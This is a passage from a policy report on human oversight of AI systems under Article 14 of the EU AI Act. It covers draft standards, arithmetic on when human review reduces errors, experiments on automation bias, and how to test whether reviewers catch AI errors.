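Laux and Ruschemeier also point out a gap in coverage. Providers can declare some systems in the Act's listed areas not to be high-risk, for instance because the system only checks a finished human assessment and isn't meant to influence it without proper human review. Article 14 then doesn't apply, although people may rely too much on a system that its provider intended only as support. (A hiring tool that profiles applicants can't use this exception.)

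Laux and Ruschemeier mainly propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias and, ideally, on how people work with AI more generally. That would keep a standard up to date, but an assessor would then have to decide what the research shows, and they describe that research as uncertain. They call empirical testing of each oversight scheme a possible "gold standard", but doubt that standards bodies will want to impose the cost on every high-risk system.

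### The draft European standard

prEN 18229-3, the draft standard that should turn Article 14 into detailed requirements, dates from July 2026. DIN published it on 7 August for comment until 7 October. DIN sells the full text from €105.20, but the contents list is free and gives the title and starting page of every clause. Readers can see from the titles which topics the draft covers, but can only infer what it requires.

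The contents list from DIN divides oversight measures into three categories:

- **Retrospective review measures.** A person presumably examines outputs after the system has produced them, as when a recruiter checks the day's rejections.
- **Alert-triggered intervention measures.** The system, or something watching it, calls a person when it detects a problem, such as a two-column CV.
- **Continuous monitoring measures.** A person watches the system as it works, as a surgeon might watch a surgical robot.

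A clause titled "Reaction timeframe" comes before these. An alert is useful only if a person can notice it, understand it and act before the harm occurs. If a robot's slip would injure a patient within three seconds and the surgeon needs five to react, even a clear alert won't prevent the injury. The clause two places later, on "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention", apparently deals with such cases. It isn't clear from the title whether the provider must then add an automatic safeguard, slow the system down or simply document the problem. These options would protect the patient to very different degrees.

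A further clause covers "Overload and conflict". A hospital recruiter who needs six minutes per application can review 70 in a seven-hour day. If the tool sends her 200 a day, she must either spend only about two minutes on each or let a backlog grow. A standard could require the provider to state how long a competent review takes, and an assessor could compare that with the hospital's staffing. But according to the scope on the website of BSI, the British standards body, the draft is mainly for organisations that put systems on the market, so it may contain little about how the hospital staffs its reviews.

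The draft has clauses on measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including one titled "Limitations on residual risk". If that clause limits how much risk a provider can pass on, it could be among the most useful in the document. It might stop a provider from selling a tool that misreads 40% of two-column CVs and relying on recruiters to catch the mistakes.

One clause covers awareness of automation bias and another covers testing for it. The testing clause goes further than the wording of Article 14 and is closer to what Laux and Ruschemeier want. But it takes up less than a page, since it and the next clause both start on page 21. That is enough room for a duty to test, but probably not for a detailed procedure with sample sizes and a pass mark.

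Four clauses cover the functions that let people intervene: disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition. The hospital's recruiter would disregard a score by deciding without it and override a proposed rejection by inviting the applicant. To reverse a rejection already sent, she would have to withdraw it, and a button that changes the database entry achieves little unless someone also tells the applicant.

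Remote biometric identification has a longer set of clauses, including "Manual reviewer independence mechanisms" and technical measures to prevent unreviewed identifications. Independence reduces the chance that both reviewers make the same error. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two reviewers wrongly confirms 30% of false matches. Both will confirm a false match 9% of the time if they judge independently, but 30% of the time if the second always follows the first. The EDPS describes a parallel form of double review in which neither person knows the other's decision. Even then, two people looking at the same blurred photograph may make the same mistake, so the true figure will probably be between 9% and 30%.

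### Control is not yet oversight

SC 42, the international committee, approaches human oversight from an engineering perspective. Its 2024 technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, calls controllability a "technical prerequisite of human oversight" and sets two conditions for it. The system must be able to show its state to a controller, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions. A hiring tool that finishes its batch of rejections after the recruiter presses stop would fail the second condition.

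The specification also covers the time and other resources needed to hand over control, and it recommends carefully considering irreversible side effects. Testers can check much of this without involving reviewers, which makes it easier to standardise than how a reviewer behaves when tired.

ISO/IEC's definition of a "safe state" is less useful for protecting the people whom decisions affect. In one of ISO/IEC's examples, a system wrongly predicts that a borrower won't repay and blocks the loan. ISO/IEC classes this as a failure to operate as specified but not as an unsafe state. Oversight under Article 14 of the EU AI Act also protects fundamental rights, so an overseer ought to stop a credit system that unlawfully turns away newcomers, even though the system could be in a "safe state" by ISO/IEC's definition.

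A second document, the draft ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), extends TS 8200 to human control and monitoring throughout a system's life. It reached the enquiry stage in November 2025, and the public could comment until February 2026. The draft could help a hospital plan its reviews, but as guidance it can't support a presumption of conformity, so providers who want one will have to wait for the European text.

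### When review reduces errors

All these texts are based on the assumption that adding a competent person improves decisions. But a reviewer can overturn right outputs as well as wrong ones, so whether decisions improve depends partly on how many of each the reviewer overturns. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework that draws on fields from computer science to law, therefore includes the risks introduced by human intervention as well as those of the AI.

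Suppose a system makes N decisions, of which a share e is wrong. A reviewer checks them all, catches a share c of the wrong ones and wrongly overturns a share f of the right ones. She fixes c·e·N errors and creates f·(1 − e)·N new ones. Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if:

c·e > f·(1 − e)

Suppose 50 of 1,000 decisions are wrong, and a reviewer catches 40% of the wrong ones but also overturns 3% of the right ones. She fixes 20 errors and creates 28.5, so the total rises from 50 to 58.5. These figures are illustrative, but experiments have measured real catch rates.

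The reviewer overturns few right decisions, but she still adds more errors than she corrects. Right outputs outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so to reduce errors she has to be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong output as a right one, and she is only about 13 times as likely. If the provider improves the system until 1% of its outputs are wrong, the required ratio rises to 99. A reviewer who reduced errors with the old version may therefore add errors with the new one, even if she works just as carefully.

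The result changes if she reviews only the 100 outputs about which the system is least certain, and 30 of those are wrong.

| | Review of all 1,000 | Review of the 100 least certain |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs reviewed | 50 | 30 |
| Right outputs reviewed | 950 | 70 |
| Errors fixed (40% of wrong outputs) | 20 | 12 |
| Errors created (3% of right outputs) | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| Errors remaining in all 1,000 | 58.5 | 40.1 |

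Selective review fixes fewer errors, but it leaves fewer errors overall and takes a tenth of the work. The inequality can also be used to choose which outputs to send for review, by rearranging it as e > f/(c + f). For this reviewer, f/(c + f) is about 7%, so she reduces errors in any group of outputs with a higher error rate than that and adds errors in any group with a lower one.

The calculation gives all errors equal weight, but often some are worse than others. If the 1,000 outputs are proposed rejections, correcting an error gives a suitable applicant an interview she would otherwise have missed. Introducing an error gives an unsuitable applicant an interview, which takes perhaps an hour of the hospital's time. If the hospital considers missing a suitable applicant twice as serious as interviewing an unsuitable one, the full review has a benefit of 40 and a harm of 28.5, so it is justified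 after all. A standard can require the provider to calculate the benefit and the harm, but the weights depend on whose interests count, as they did with the lender's thresholds.

It also assumes that catching an error fixes it. That is true for yes-or-no decisions, but a doctor who rightly rejects a system's diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that write, defend and test software, suggests comparing how often reviewers override a system with how often the system errs. It argues that reviewers who never override a system known to make errors aren't really reviewing. The comparison is a good way to detect rubber-stamping, but an override rate close to the error rate is little evidence that review helps. The reviewer who checked all 1,000 outputs made the decisions worse, even though she overrode 48.5 of them, or 4.85%,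 close to the system's 5% error rate.

The paper's other indicator, the share of planted faults that reviewers catch, is more informative because it estimates c. The EDPS describes a similar practice at airports, where screening software inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable intervals and gives the screener immediate feedback. To estimate f as well, testers would need to include outputs they know to be right and count how many the reviewers overturn. Adding these to a test with planted errors would take fairly little extra work, and under a standard that required only the catch rate, reviewers who overturn nearly everything would score well.

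### Choosing what to review

Sending the least certain outputs to a person works only if she is good at judging them. Some cases are uncertain because the software has trouble with something that a person can see at once, such as a second column. Others are uncertain because the evidence is poor, and a person may do no better. If the reviewer caught 20% of the errors in the 100 uncertain outputs and overturned 10% of the correct ones, she would fix 6 errors and create 7. Providers should measure c and f on the cases that reviewers will receive.

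The system may also assign high confidence to a wrong output. In the example, 20 errors remain among the 900 outputs that nobody reviews. The language model that missed the clerk's job may have returned a work history with no indication of uncertainty, and the scoring program would then have had no basis for reporting low confidence. The EDPS calls it a flawed assumption that systems will refer unusual cases to people.

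Reviewing all 900 would not help, because the same reviewer would fix 8 errors and create about 26. If the provider knows of a specific weakness, it can send the affected cases to a person whatever their confidence score. For example, if the tool misreads 40% of two-column CVs, the error rate for those CVs is far above the 7% threshold beyond which this reviewer fixes more errors than they create.

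To find unknown weaknesses, the hospital can check a random sample of the remaining 900 outputs. A sample of 90 would contain two errors on average, so checking it would correct very few errors directly. But it can show how many high-confidence errors there are and what they have in common, provided the checkers work more carefully than the ordinary reviewer. If successive samples show that the software has omitted jobs listed in a second column for several applicants, the provider can repair the software for everyone.

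The EDPS notes that sampling usually happens after decisions have taken effect, and that errors affecting people outside the sample may go unnoticed. It recommends samples that represent different groups, higher sampling rates for risky or uncertain cases, and a process for using the results to improve the system and reviewers' training. The timing of review should also depend on the stakes. The hospital can check a sample of interview invitations afterwards, but it should check rejections before it fills the post.

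### AI agents that act faster than people can check

Reviewing each action in advance becomes impractical when an AI agent carries out many steps on its own. Suppose the hospital gives an agent the whole recruitment process, and the agent can send 20 rejections a minute. A recruiter who takes six minutes per file can't keep up. If she notices a fault after 15 minutes, 300 people have already received a rejection.

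*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes using a review queue only if the time available for a decision is longer than a competent reviewer needs. Otherwise the organisation should set an "envelope" in advance, which limits what the system may do alone. The hospital could let the agent score applications and arrange interviews freely but hold every rejection for 24 hours. The recruiter who noticed the fault after 15 minutes could then cancel all 300 rejections. A limit of one rejection a minute would be weaker, because 15 people would be rejected before the recruiter noticed.

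The person's job is then to set the limits and watch for patterns. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that this kind of supervision can cover many more actions but tends to detect harm to individuals late, and that it depends on a record of the agent's actions as well as its predictions. The European logging draft could help provide that record if providers interpret "event" to include each action an agent takes.

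Under TS 8200, the "controller" can be a human or another external agent, so a monitoring program could halt the recruitment agent within milliseconds if rejections suddenly doubled. But Article 14 requires that natural persons be able to oversee the system, so the program could support the recruiter but not replace her. Someone would also have to test the program, which may miss the same errors as the agent if both rely on the same language model.

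ISO/IEC describes a system as out of control when it can't receive or carry out feasible instructions. An agent might respond to a stop button at once while a separate email service keeps sending messages the agent has already queued. An assessor should therefore check whether the messages stop as well as the agent. It is unclear how far prEN 18229-3 covers this. The clause on infeasible real-time intervention is the obvious place for it, but no title in the contents list mentions agents.

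### Laws outside the EU

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is fairly close to the European approach. Businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, or products and services that use it, must have people manage and supervise the AI. Like the EU AI Act, the law sets no minimum share of errors that these people must catch.

The United Kingdom's rules focus on the decision rather than the system. Under its data protection law, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if no person had "meaningful" involvement in it. If such a decision significantly affects someone, the organisation must tell them about it and let them make their case, contest the decision and have a person intervene. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, which relies on an analysis by the law firm TLT, a person who merely rubber-stamps an automated output would not meet the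 standard in draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office.

A British hospital therefore couldn't avoid these duties by having a recruiter confirm each rejection in eight seconds. Courts have ruled on a related provision, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The AI Act also places duties on the provider, whereas the British rule applies only to the organisation that makes the decision.

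Review at the applicant's request can also catch errors that confidence scores miss. The billing clerk knows that she held the missing job for three years, even if the tool gave its version of her work history a high confidence score. But she can point out the mistake only if the hospital shows her the history that the tool extracted. A letter with only her score of 54 would not be enough.

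## Controlled experiments on whether people catch AI errors

Someone would have to test the hospital's recruiter to learn whether she would have caught the missing job with more time or a better screen. Researchers have run many such tests by giving people outputs known to be wrong and counting how many they miss.

### Commission and omission

In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues distinguished two errors that people make with automated aids. An error of commission is following wrong advice when other available information contradicts it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the aid didn't flag it. The recruiter who confirmed the clerk's rejection made an error of commission. She would make an error of omission if the tool was supposed to flag two-column CVs and she overlooked one because it had no flag.

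*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a simple flight simulator and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended actions, while the rest had only the instruments. The researchers told the first group that the instruments were always right but the monitor could be wrong. The monitor failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aviation Today (2000) gives these rates as 41% and 3%. On another six events, the monitor recommended an action that the instruments contradicted, and students followed the recommendation an average of 3.92 times (65%).

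Students who used the monitor still did better overall. They responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because it helped them on the 88 events that it got right. They underestimated how many events it announced, guessing about 81% when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the monitor let them offload responsibility made more errors of both kinds.

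Professional pilots did no better in a related simulation. According to Aviation Today, nearly all shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire to check. Afterwards, the same pilots said a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, so interviews alone would have overstated how carefully they checked.

### Specialists who receive wrong advice

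Some of the best recent evidence comes from breast screening, where later scans or biopsies usually establish the right answer. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on a study by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham, published in *Radiology* in July 2026. Ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial tool. The readers had a median of 14 years' experience, according to the team's meeting abstract, *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues.

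The tool missed the cancer in 14 cases. The median reader detected 71% of these cancers working alone, but only 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less when they used it. In the 14 healthy cases where the tool raised a false alarm, however, readers correctly cleared 39% with the tool and 21% without it. A single score for "human oversight" would hide that the same people became worse at catching one kind of error and better at avoiding another.

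The study had only ten readers, and all of them worked without AI first, so something other than the tool may have changed in the six weeks. But each reader judged the same images both times, so a difference in difficulty can't explain the drop.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, using suggestions presented as coming from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46%.

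These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so the gap includes any help the right suggestions gave as well as the harm done by the wrong ones. The Nottingham comparison with unaided reading better isolates that harm, although its sample is smaller.

Other studies found less deference. In one from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in around a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers were more willing to overturn a wrong first opinion from AI than one from a colleague, with about twice the odds of a correct final decision. Final accuracy was still lower with AI as first reader (80.8% against 85.0%), because at the chosen setting the AI raised more false alarms than the human readers, and the second readers' extra scepticism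 didn't make up for this.

Language models give advice in prose, which may be harder to resist. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions given to half of the physicians, who scored significantly lower than those given error-free suggestions. The trial doesn't separate the harm of bad advice from the benefit of good advice. However, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong recommendations reduced accuracy below the level people achieved without AI.

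### When a person improves on the system

A reviewer who rejects all advice would do well on a test made up of wrong advice but would be a poor reviewer. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) addresses the broader question of how people and AI perform together when the AI's outputs include both right and wrong ones. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences as Hedges' g, which expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, so that studies with different scoring can be combined.

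People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on which was better. The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54).

Two tasks from one of the pooled experiments illustrate the difference. In both of them the AI alone was right 73% of the time.

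| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

For every 100 decisions, people added a net four errors in the first task and removed a net 17 in the second. The AI's error rate was the same in both tasks, so the difference came from which outputs people overturned. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

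As in the earlier calculation, a reviewer may become less useful as the system improves. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, but most of that advantage did not carry over to the physicians who could use it. Medical Economics reports that a review of 52 clinical studies likewise found no advantage for physician-AI teams over medical AI alone. It partly attributes this to algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and override algorithmic advice even when it is better.

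Oversight can still be useful where the system is more accurate than the person, because averages count all errors equally, while an overseer may be there to prevent a few disastrous ones. In over 95% of the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues studied, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the work between person and AI in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The evidence against reviewing everything is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular form of selective review.

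### Overseers in hiring and lending

The closest evidence for the hospital's recruiter comes from *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), which reports an experiment by the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Members of the public first did sums for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job, or decided how much money to return to a lender. In the summer of 2023, the professionals chose whom to "hire" or "lend to" from 12 pairs of these people, and their pay depended on how well their choices performed.

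A third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. Those who decided alone favoured women and Germans. Those who used the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. Those who used the fair AI showed no gender bias, but the nationality bias remained.

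The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one, and they didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

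A high override rate can make reviewers look more independent of an AI than they are. These professionals frequently rejected the AI's recommendations, but the discriminatory AI still changed whom they favoured. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

That conclusion is sound for reviewers using their own judgment, but the experiment didn't test reviewers whose job was to remove discrimination. Nobody rewarded the participants for fairness. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, interviewees described their role as representing their employer's perspective and asked for better guidance on when to override. Reviewers might behave differently if they had clear instructions and an employer who wanted discrimination reported.

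### Remedies

Explanations are the remedy designers use most often, but they made no significant difference on average in the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which applies research on human reviewers to language models that check code, summarises earlier work in which explanations increased over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone.

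The condition about easy checking probably explains much of the disagreement. Suppose the hiring tool justifies the clerk's rejection with "three years less experience than required". This explanation is clear and relevant, and it makes the wrong result more convincing. If the screen instead showed the extracted work history beside the CV, without any argument, the recruiter could see in seconds that a job is missing. A standard should therefore include a test of whether an explanation makes errors quicker to find. The earlier credit scorecard would probably do well on that test.

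Knowing how a system works in general seems to help less. The Parliament Magazine describes an experiment in which people learned how an algorithm worked and used it over several rounds, but did not learn to disregard its poor recommendations.

Displays of confidence had no significant average effect in the pooled experiments either, but a different kind of display helped in a newer trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

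Three other language models of different families produced the traffic light, so it was closer to a second opinion than to a confidence score. It could warn physicians about an error that ChatGPT had made confidently. But if all the models made the same mistake, the light might be green for a wrong diagnosis, and physicians might check less than they would have without it. The trial also combined the traffic light with the benchmark figure, so it can't show which helped.

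Making people decide before they see the recommendation also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares participants from the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, had them make an identification before receiving AI advice. It coded 9.0% of cases in one sample and 3.9% in the other as automation bias. These rates are far below those for radiologists, but the tasks differ too much to attribute the gap to the order of the steps. A recruiter who must judge each CV before seeing its score does all the work the tool was supposed to save, so the method is better suited to a sample of files or a small set of doubtful ones.

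A simpler remedy is to make the system easy to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. Many employers require a written reason to override a system's decision but only a click to confirm it, which encourages people to confirm. An assessor could check for this by counting the steps each option takes.

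Training has had mixed results. In a second simulator experiment with 144 students, Skitka taught some of them about the two kinds of error and how to avoid both. Those students made an average of 2.59 errors of commission out of a possible six, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but no fewer errors of omission. Neither telling students that they must verify the monitor's recommendations nor putting the word "Verify" on the screen had a reliable effect. The 20-hour course on AI evidently didn't protect the physicians in the ChatGPT trial. Practice with the specific errors that a tool makes looks more promising than general lessons, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that training include cases known to be wrong.

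Skitka also found that adding a second person didn't reduce either kind of error. This is relevant to the AI Act's rule that two people must verify a biometric match, but it doesn't show that the rule won't work. The Act requires the two people to verify the match separately, while Skitka's students worked side by side and the second also had arithmetic to do.

Warnings seem to be the weakest safeguard against automation bias. Skitka's students knew that the monitor could be wrong, and the Joint Research Centre told its professionals that relying on the generic AI might lead them to discriminate, yet both groups still relied on the systems. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. A provider who meets the duty on automation bias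 by putting a warning in the manual therefore has little reason to expect fewer errors.

Nearly all these experiments use planted errors to measure reviewers, and the method has a good record for that purpose. None of them tests whether planting errors regularly, as airports do with fictional threats, keeps reviewers alert over months. It may well do so, but a standard that required it for that reason would be based on a guess.

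### What the laboratory leaves out

Most of the experiments contain far more errors than a product that anyone would want to buy.

| Experiment | Wrong outputs |
|---|---|
| Skitka, first simulator study | 12 of 100 events |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 50 mammograms |
| Nottingham mammography study | 28 of 60 cases |
| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases |

It is hard to say which way this distorts the results. People who keep meeting errors may become suspicious and catch more of them than they would in ordinary work. But experimenters may choose errors that are unusually hard to notice, which would lead people to catch fewer.

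The stakes in these experiments are also low. The hiring professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment earned about €6 each, and Skitka's students took part for course credit. A radiologist with a real patient has more reason to be careful, but may also be under time pressure from a waiting list. Volunteers may differ from colleagues who don't take part, and a session of an hour or two can't show how someone reviews after six months, when they may have tired of the tool or learned its weaknesses.

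One trial in ordinary care gives some reason for optimism. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with those of doctors who did not, and a classifier could barely tell the two sets of notes apart. The doctors with the chatbot were evidently not copying it wholesale, but the notes would also have been similar if they had ignored it altogether, and the comparison doesn't show how many of its errors they would have caught.

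Most of the AI systems are also old. The experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled end in mid-2023, and even ChatGPT-5.1 was no longer current by late 2026. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which leaves less for a reviewer to correct, but they may also be more persuasive when wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but reports finding no direct test of it.

A standard has to require a test with the actual tool and people like those who will use it, because the rate at which people catch AI errors in radiology can't be applied to recruitment.

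### How to run a compliance test

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways of checking oversight. An assessor can work through a checklist, which might ask whether there is a stop button and whether reviewers have been told about automation bias. Or the assessor can observe reviewers at work and measure whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. Checklists are cheap, but an assessor who uses one may approve oversight that doesn't work. Experiments provide real evidence but need specialist staff, and they may need repeating whenever the software or the personnel change.

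Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with an experiment where the checklist gives no clear answer. Another way to divide the work is by subject. A checklist is good enough for the stop button, but the record of the pilots who shut down their engines suggests that only an experiment can establish whether people catch errors. For the hospital's hiring tool, it could go as follows:

1. The provider declares which errors reviewers are supposed to catch, and the assessor records the pass mark before anyone sees a result.
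2. Experienced recruiters prepare 500 applications that the tool proposes to reject, 100 of them wrongly. The wrong ones include missing jobs, misread dates and other faults found in earlier tests.
3. Twenty recruiters, similar to the tool's future users, review the files with the ordinary screen and workload. They know that the test contains errors but not where.
4. Another group judges the same applications without the tool's proposals. If they do better on the wrong ones, the tool itself is misleading people.
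5. The assessor counts the errors caught and the correct rejections overturned, separately for each kind of error.

Instead of using the second group, testers could ask each recruiter for a judgement before and after she sees the proposal. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' work with AI, recommends counting the cases in which a wrong output overturns a correct first judgement, because this separates automation bias from inability. But deciding first also reduces automation bias, so a provider who tested reviewers this way and sold a tool that showed the score immediately would overstate how well its users catch errors.

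Recruiters may be more alert than usual when one file in five is wrong. To avoid this, the hospital could mix planted errors into normal work at a rate of 2%. It would then need 5,000 files to include 100 errors, which at 70 files a day would take one recruiter about 71 working days, or a team of five about three weeks. The provider could sensibly run the concentrated test before sale, and large employers could run the slower one afterwards, with invented applicants so that nobody loses a real job. Small employers could pool their results.

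Langer and colleagues also point out that some requirements, particularly fairness, have no clear right answer, so assessors can't test them by planting errors. They can still send reviewers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender and see whether the final decisions differ on average, much as the Joint Research Centre did with its generic AI.

### A defensible pass mark

Langer and colleagues don't propose a pass mark. Requiring reviewers to catch a fixed share of wrong outputs, such as 80%, would ignore how often they override correct ones, and Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias can lead reviewers to overcorrect. A better first requirement is that review should do more good than harm at the error rate expected in use.

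Suppose the recruiters in the test catch 60 of the 100 wrong rejections and overturn 12 of the 400 correct ones, or 3%. Both figures are subject to chance, with 95% confidence intervals of about 50% to 69% for catches and 1.7% to 5.2% for wrongful overrides. A cautious assessor would use the worse end of each range, about 50% for catches and 5.2% for wrongful overrides.

| Errors per 1,000 decisions | Without review | With review, measured rates | With review, cautious rates |
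|---|---|---|---|
| Tool wrong 5% of the time | 50 | 48.5 | 74.4 |
| Tool wrong 10% of the time | 100 | 67 | 96.8 |

If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, review passes even on the cautious figures. At 5%, review appears to help slightly, but the test can't rule out considerable harm. The provider could run a larger test, improve the screen or send recruiters only the doubtful files. It could also count each wrongful rejection double, as in the earlier example. Review would then pass narrowly, with a benefit of 50 and a harm of 49.4, so someone other than the provider should set that weight.

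These ranges are too narrow if a few recruiters differ greatly from the rest. The test uses twenty people because splitting 100 wrong files between only two would reveal little about anyone else.

The second requirement should be a limit on the errors that remain after review, because it is easy to reduce a very poor tool's errors and still leave too many. If a tool is wrong 40% of the time, then at the measured rates the same recruiters would reduce the errors from 400 to 178 per 1,000, and the hospital would still make a bad decision more than once in every six. A standard for recruitment should set this limit, and could also set separate limits for the most serious errors.

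Walter (2023), in a policy brief from the German research institute ZEW, argues that nobody should rely on oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm. Article 14 would still require the provider to make oversight possible, so the stop button would stay. But the provider could no longer count human review as a safeguard when calculating the remaining risk, and would have to fix the tool or keep it off the market. The draft European standard has a short clause on testing for automation bias, and attaching this consequence to failed tests would give it some force.

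### Whether oversight excuses flawed tools

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms in government, reaches the harsher conclusion that people generally cannot do what oversight policies expect of them. He argues that the policies therefore make flawed tools look acceptable, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the person who checks the output. That person also takes the blame that should fall on those who chose the tool.

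The experiments support the first step of this argument fairly well, at least for reviewers without special help. There is less evidence for the second step, although it fits the Japanese study in which people preferred an AI-assisted care plan once they heard that a human was involved. If human involvement reassures people whether or not the reviewer catches any errors, it is useful to someone with a bad product.

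People usually respond to findings of weak oversight by calling for better design and testing. The Parliament Magazine's article argues that the AI Act should make oversight tests mandatory, and notes that people have successfully intervened when self-driving cars got into danger and that users easily spot some chatbot errors. People also improved on the AI at identifying birds, and Skitka's training removed about a third of the errors of commission. Poor results with one screen and one set of instructions therefore don't show that every arrangement will fail.

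The two positions overlap, since Green would also require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt it. They differ on what should happen when there is no evidence. Green would make the agency wait, whereas a provider under the AI Act may be able to sell a system whose reviewers nobody has tested. A standard could adopt Green's rule and still keep human oversight by not counting review as a safeguard until it has passed a test.

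His objection is hardest to answer where a proper test is impossible. A lender can plant a wrong income figure in a file to see whether the loan officer notices, but it can't do the same with the wrongful refusal of someone who would have repaid, because it doesn't know which refused applicants those are.

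## Measurements of human review in systems already in use

A lender can look up what its loan officers did with past recommendations, even though it can't plant a wrongful refusal in a test. These records cover real decisions that people made under their normal workload. However, they usually show how often reviewers departed from the system's recommendations without showing which recommendations were wrong.

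### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare way around this problem. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible child abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether to send the case for investigation, or "screen it in". In August 2016 the county gave its workers a tool that uses government records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the tool scores a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", but a worker can still decide against an investigation if a supervisor approves.

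The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, often by returning zero for items in a family's history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. They analysed data from 2015 to 2017 on 11,802 referrals in which the worker had a choice.

Workers screened in 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label and went against the tool in the other third or so. When the label was wrong, they screened in 57%, which is still above the rate of about 45% for all cases. They therefore went against wrong labels only slightly more often than correct ones.

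Workers did better when the tool understated the risk. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then opened a case for more than half of the families they visited whose risk had been understated, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the workers had picked the right families. When the tool overstated the risk, workers clearly corrected for it only at the top of the scale.

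A "wrong" score here is a displayed score that differed from the one the tool would have produced without the fault. Even the corrected score could be a poor guide to a child's safety, and nobody investigated the families whom workers screened out. The study is therefore good evidence that workers didn't follow the score blindly, but weaker evidence that their overrides protected children.

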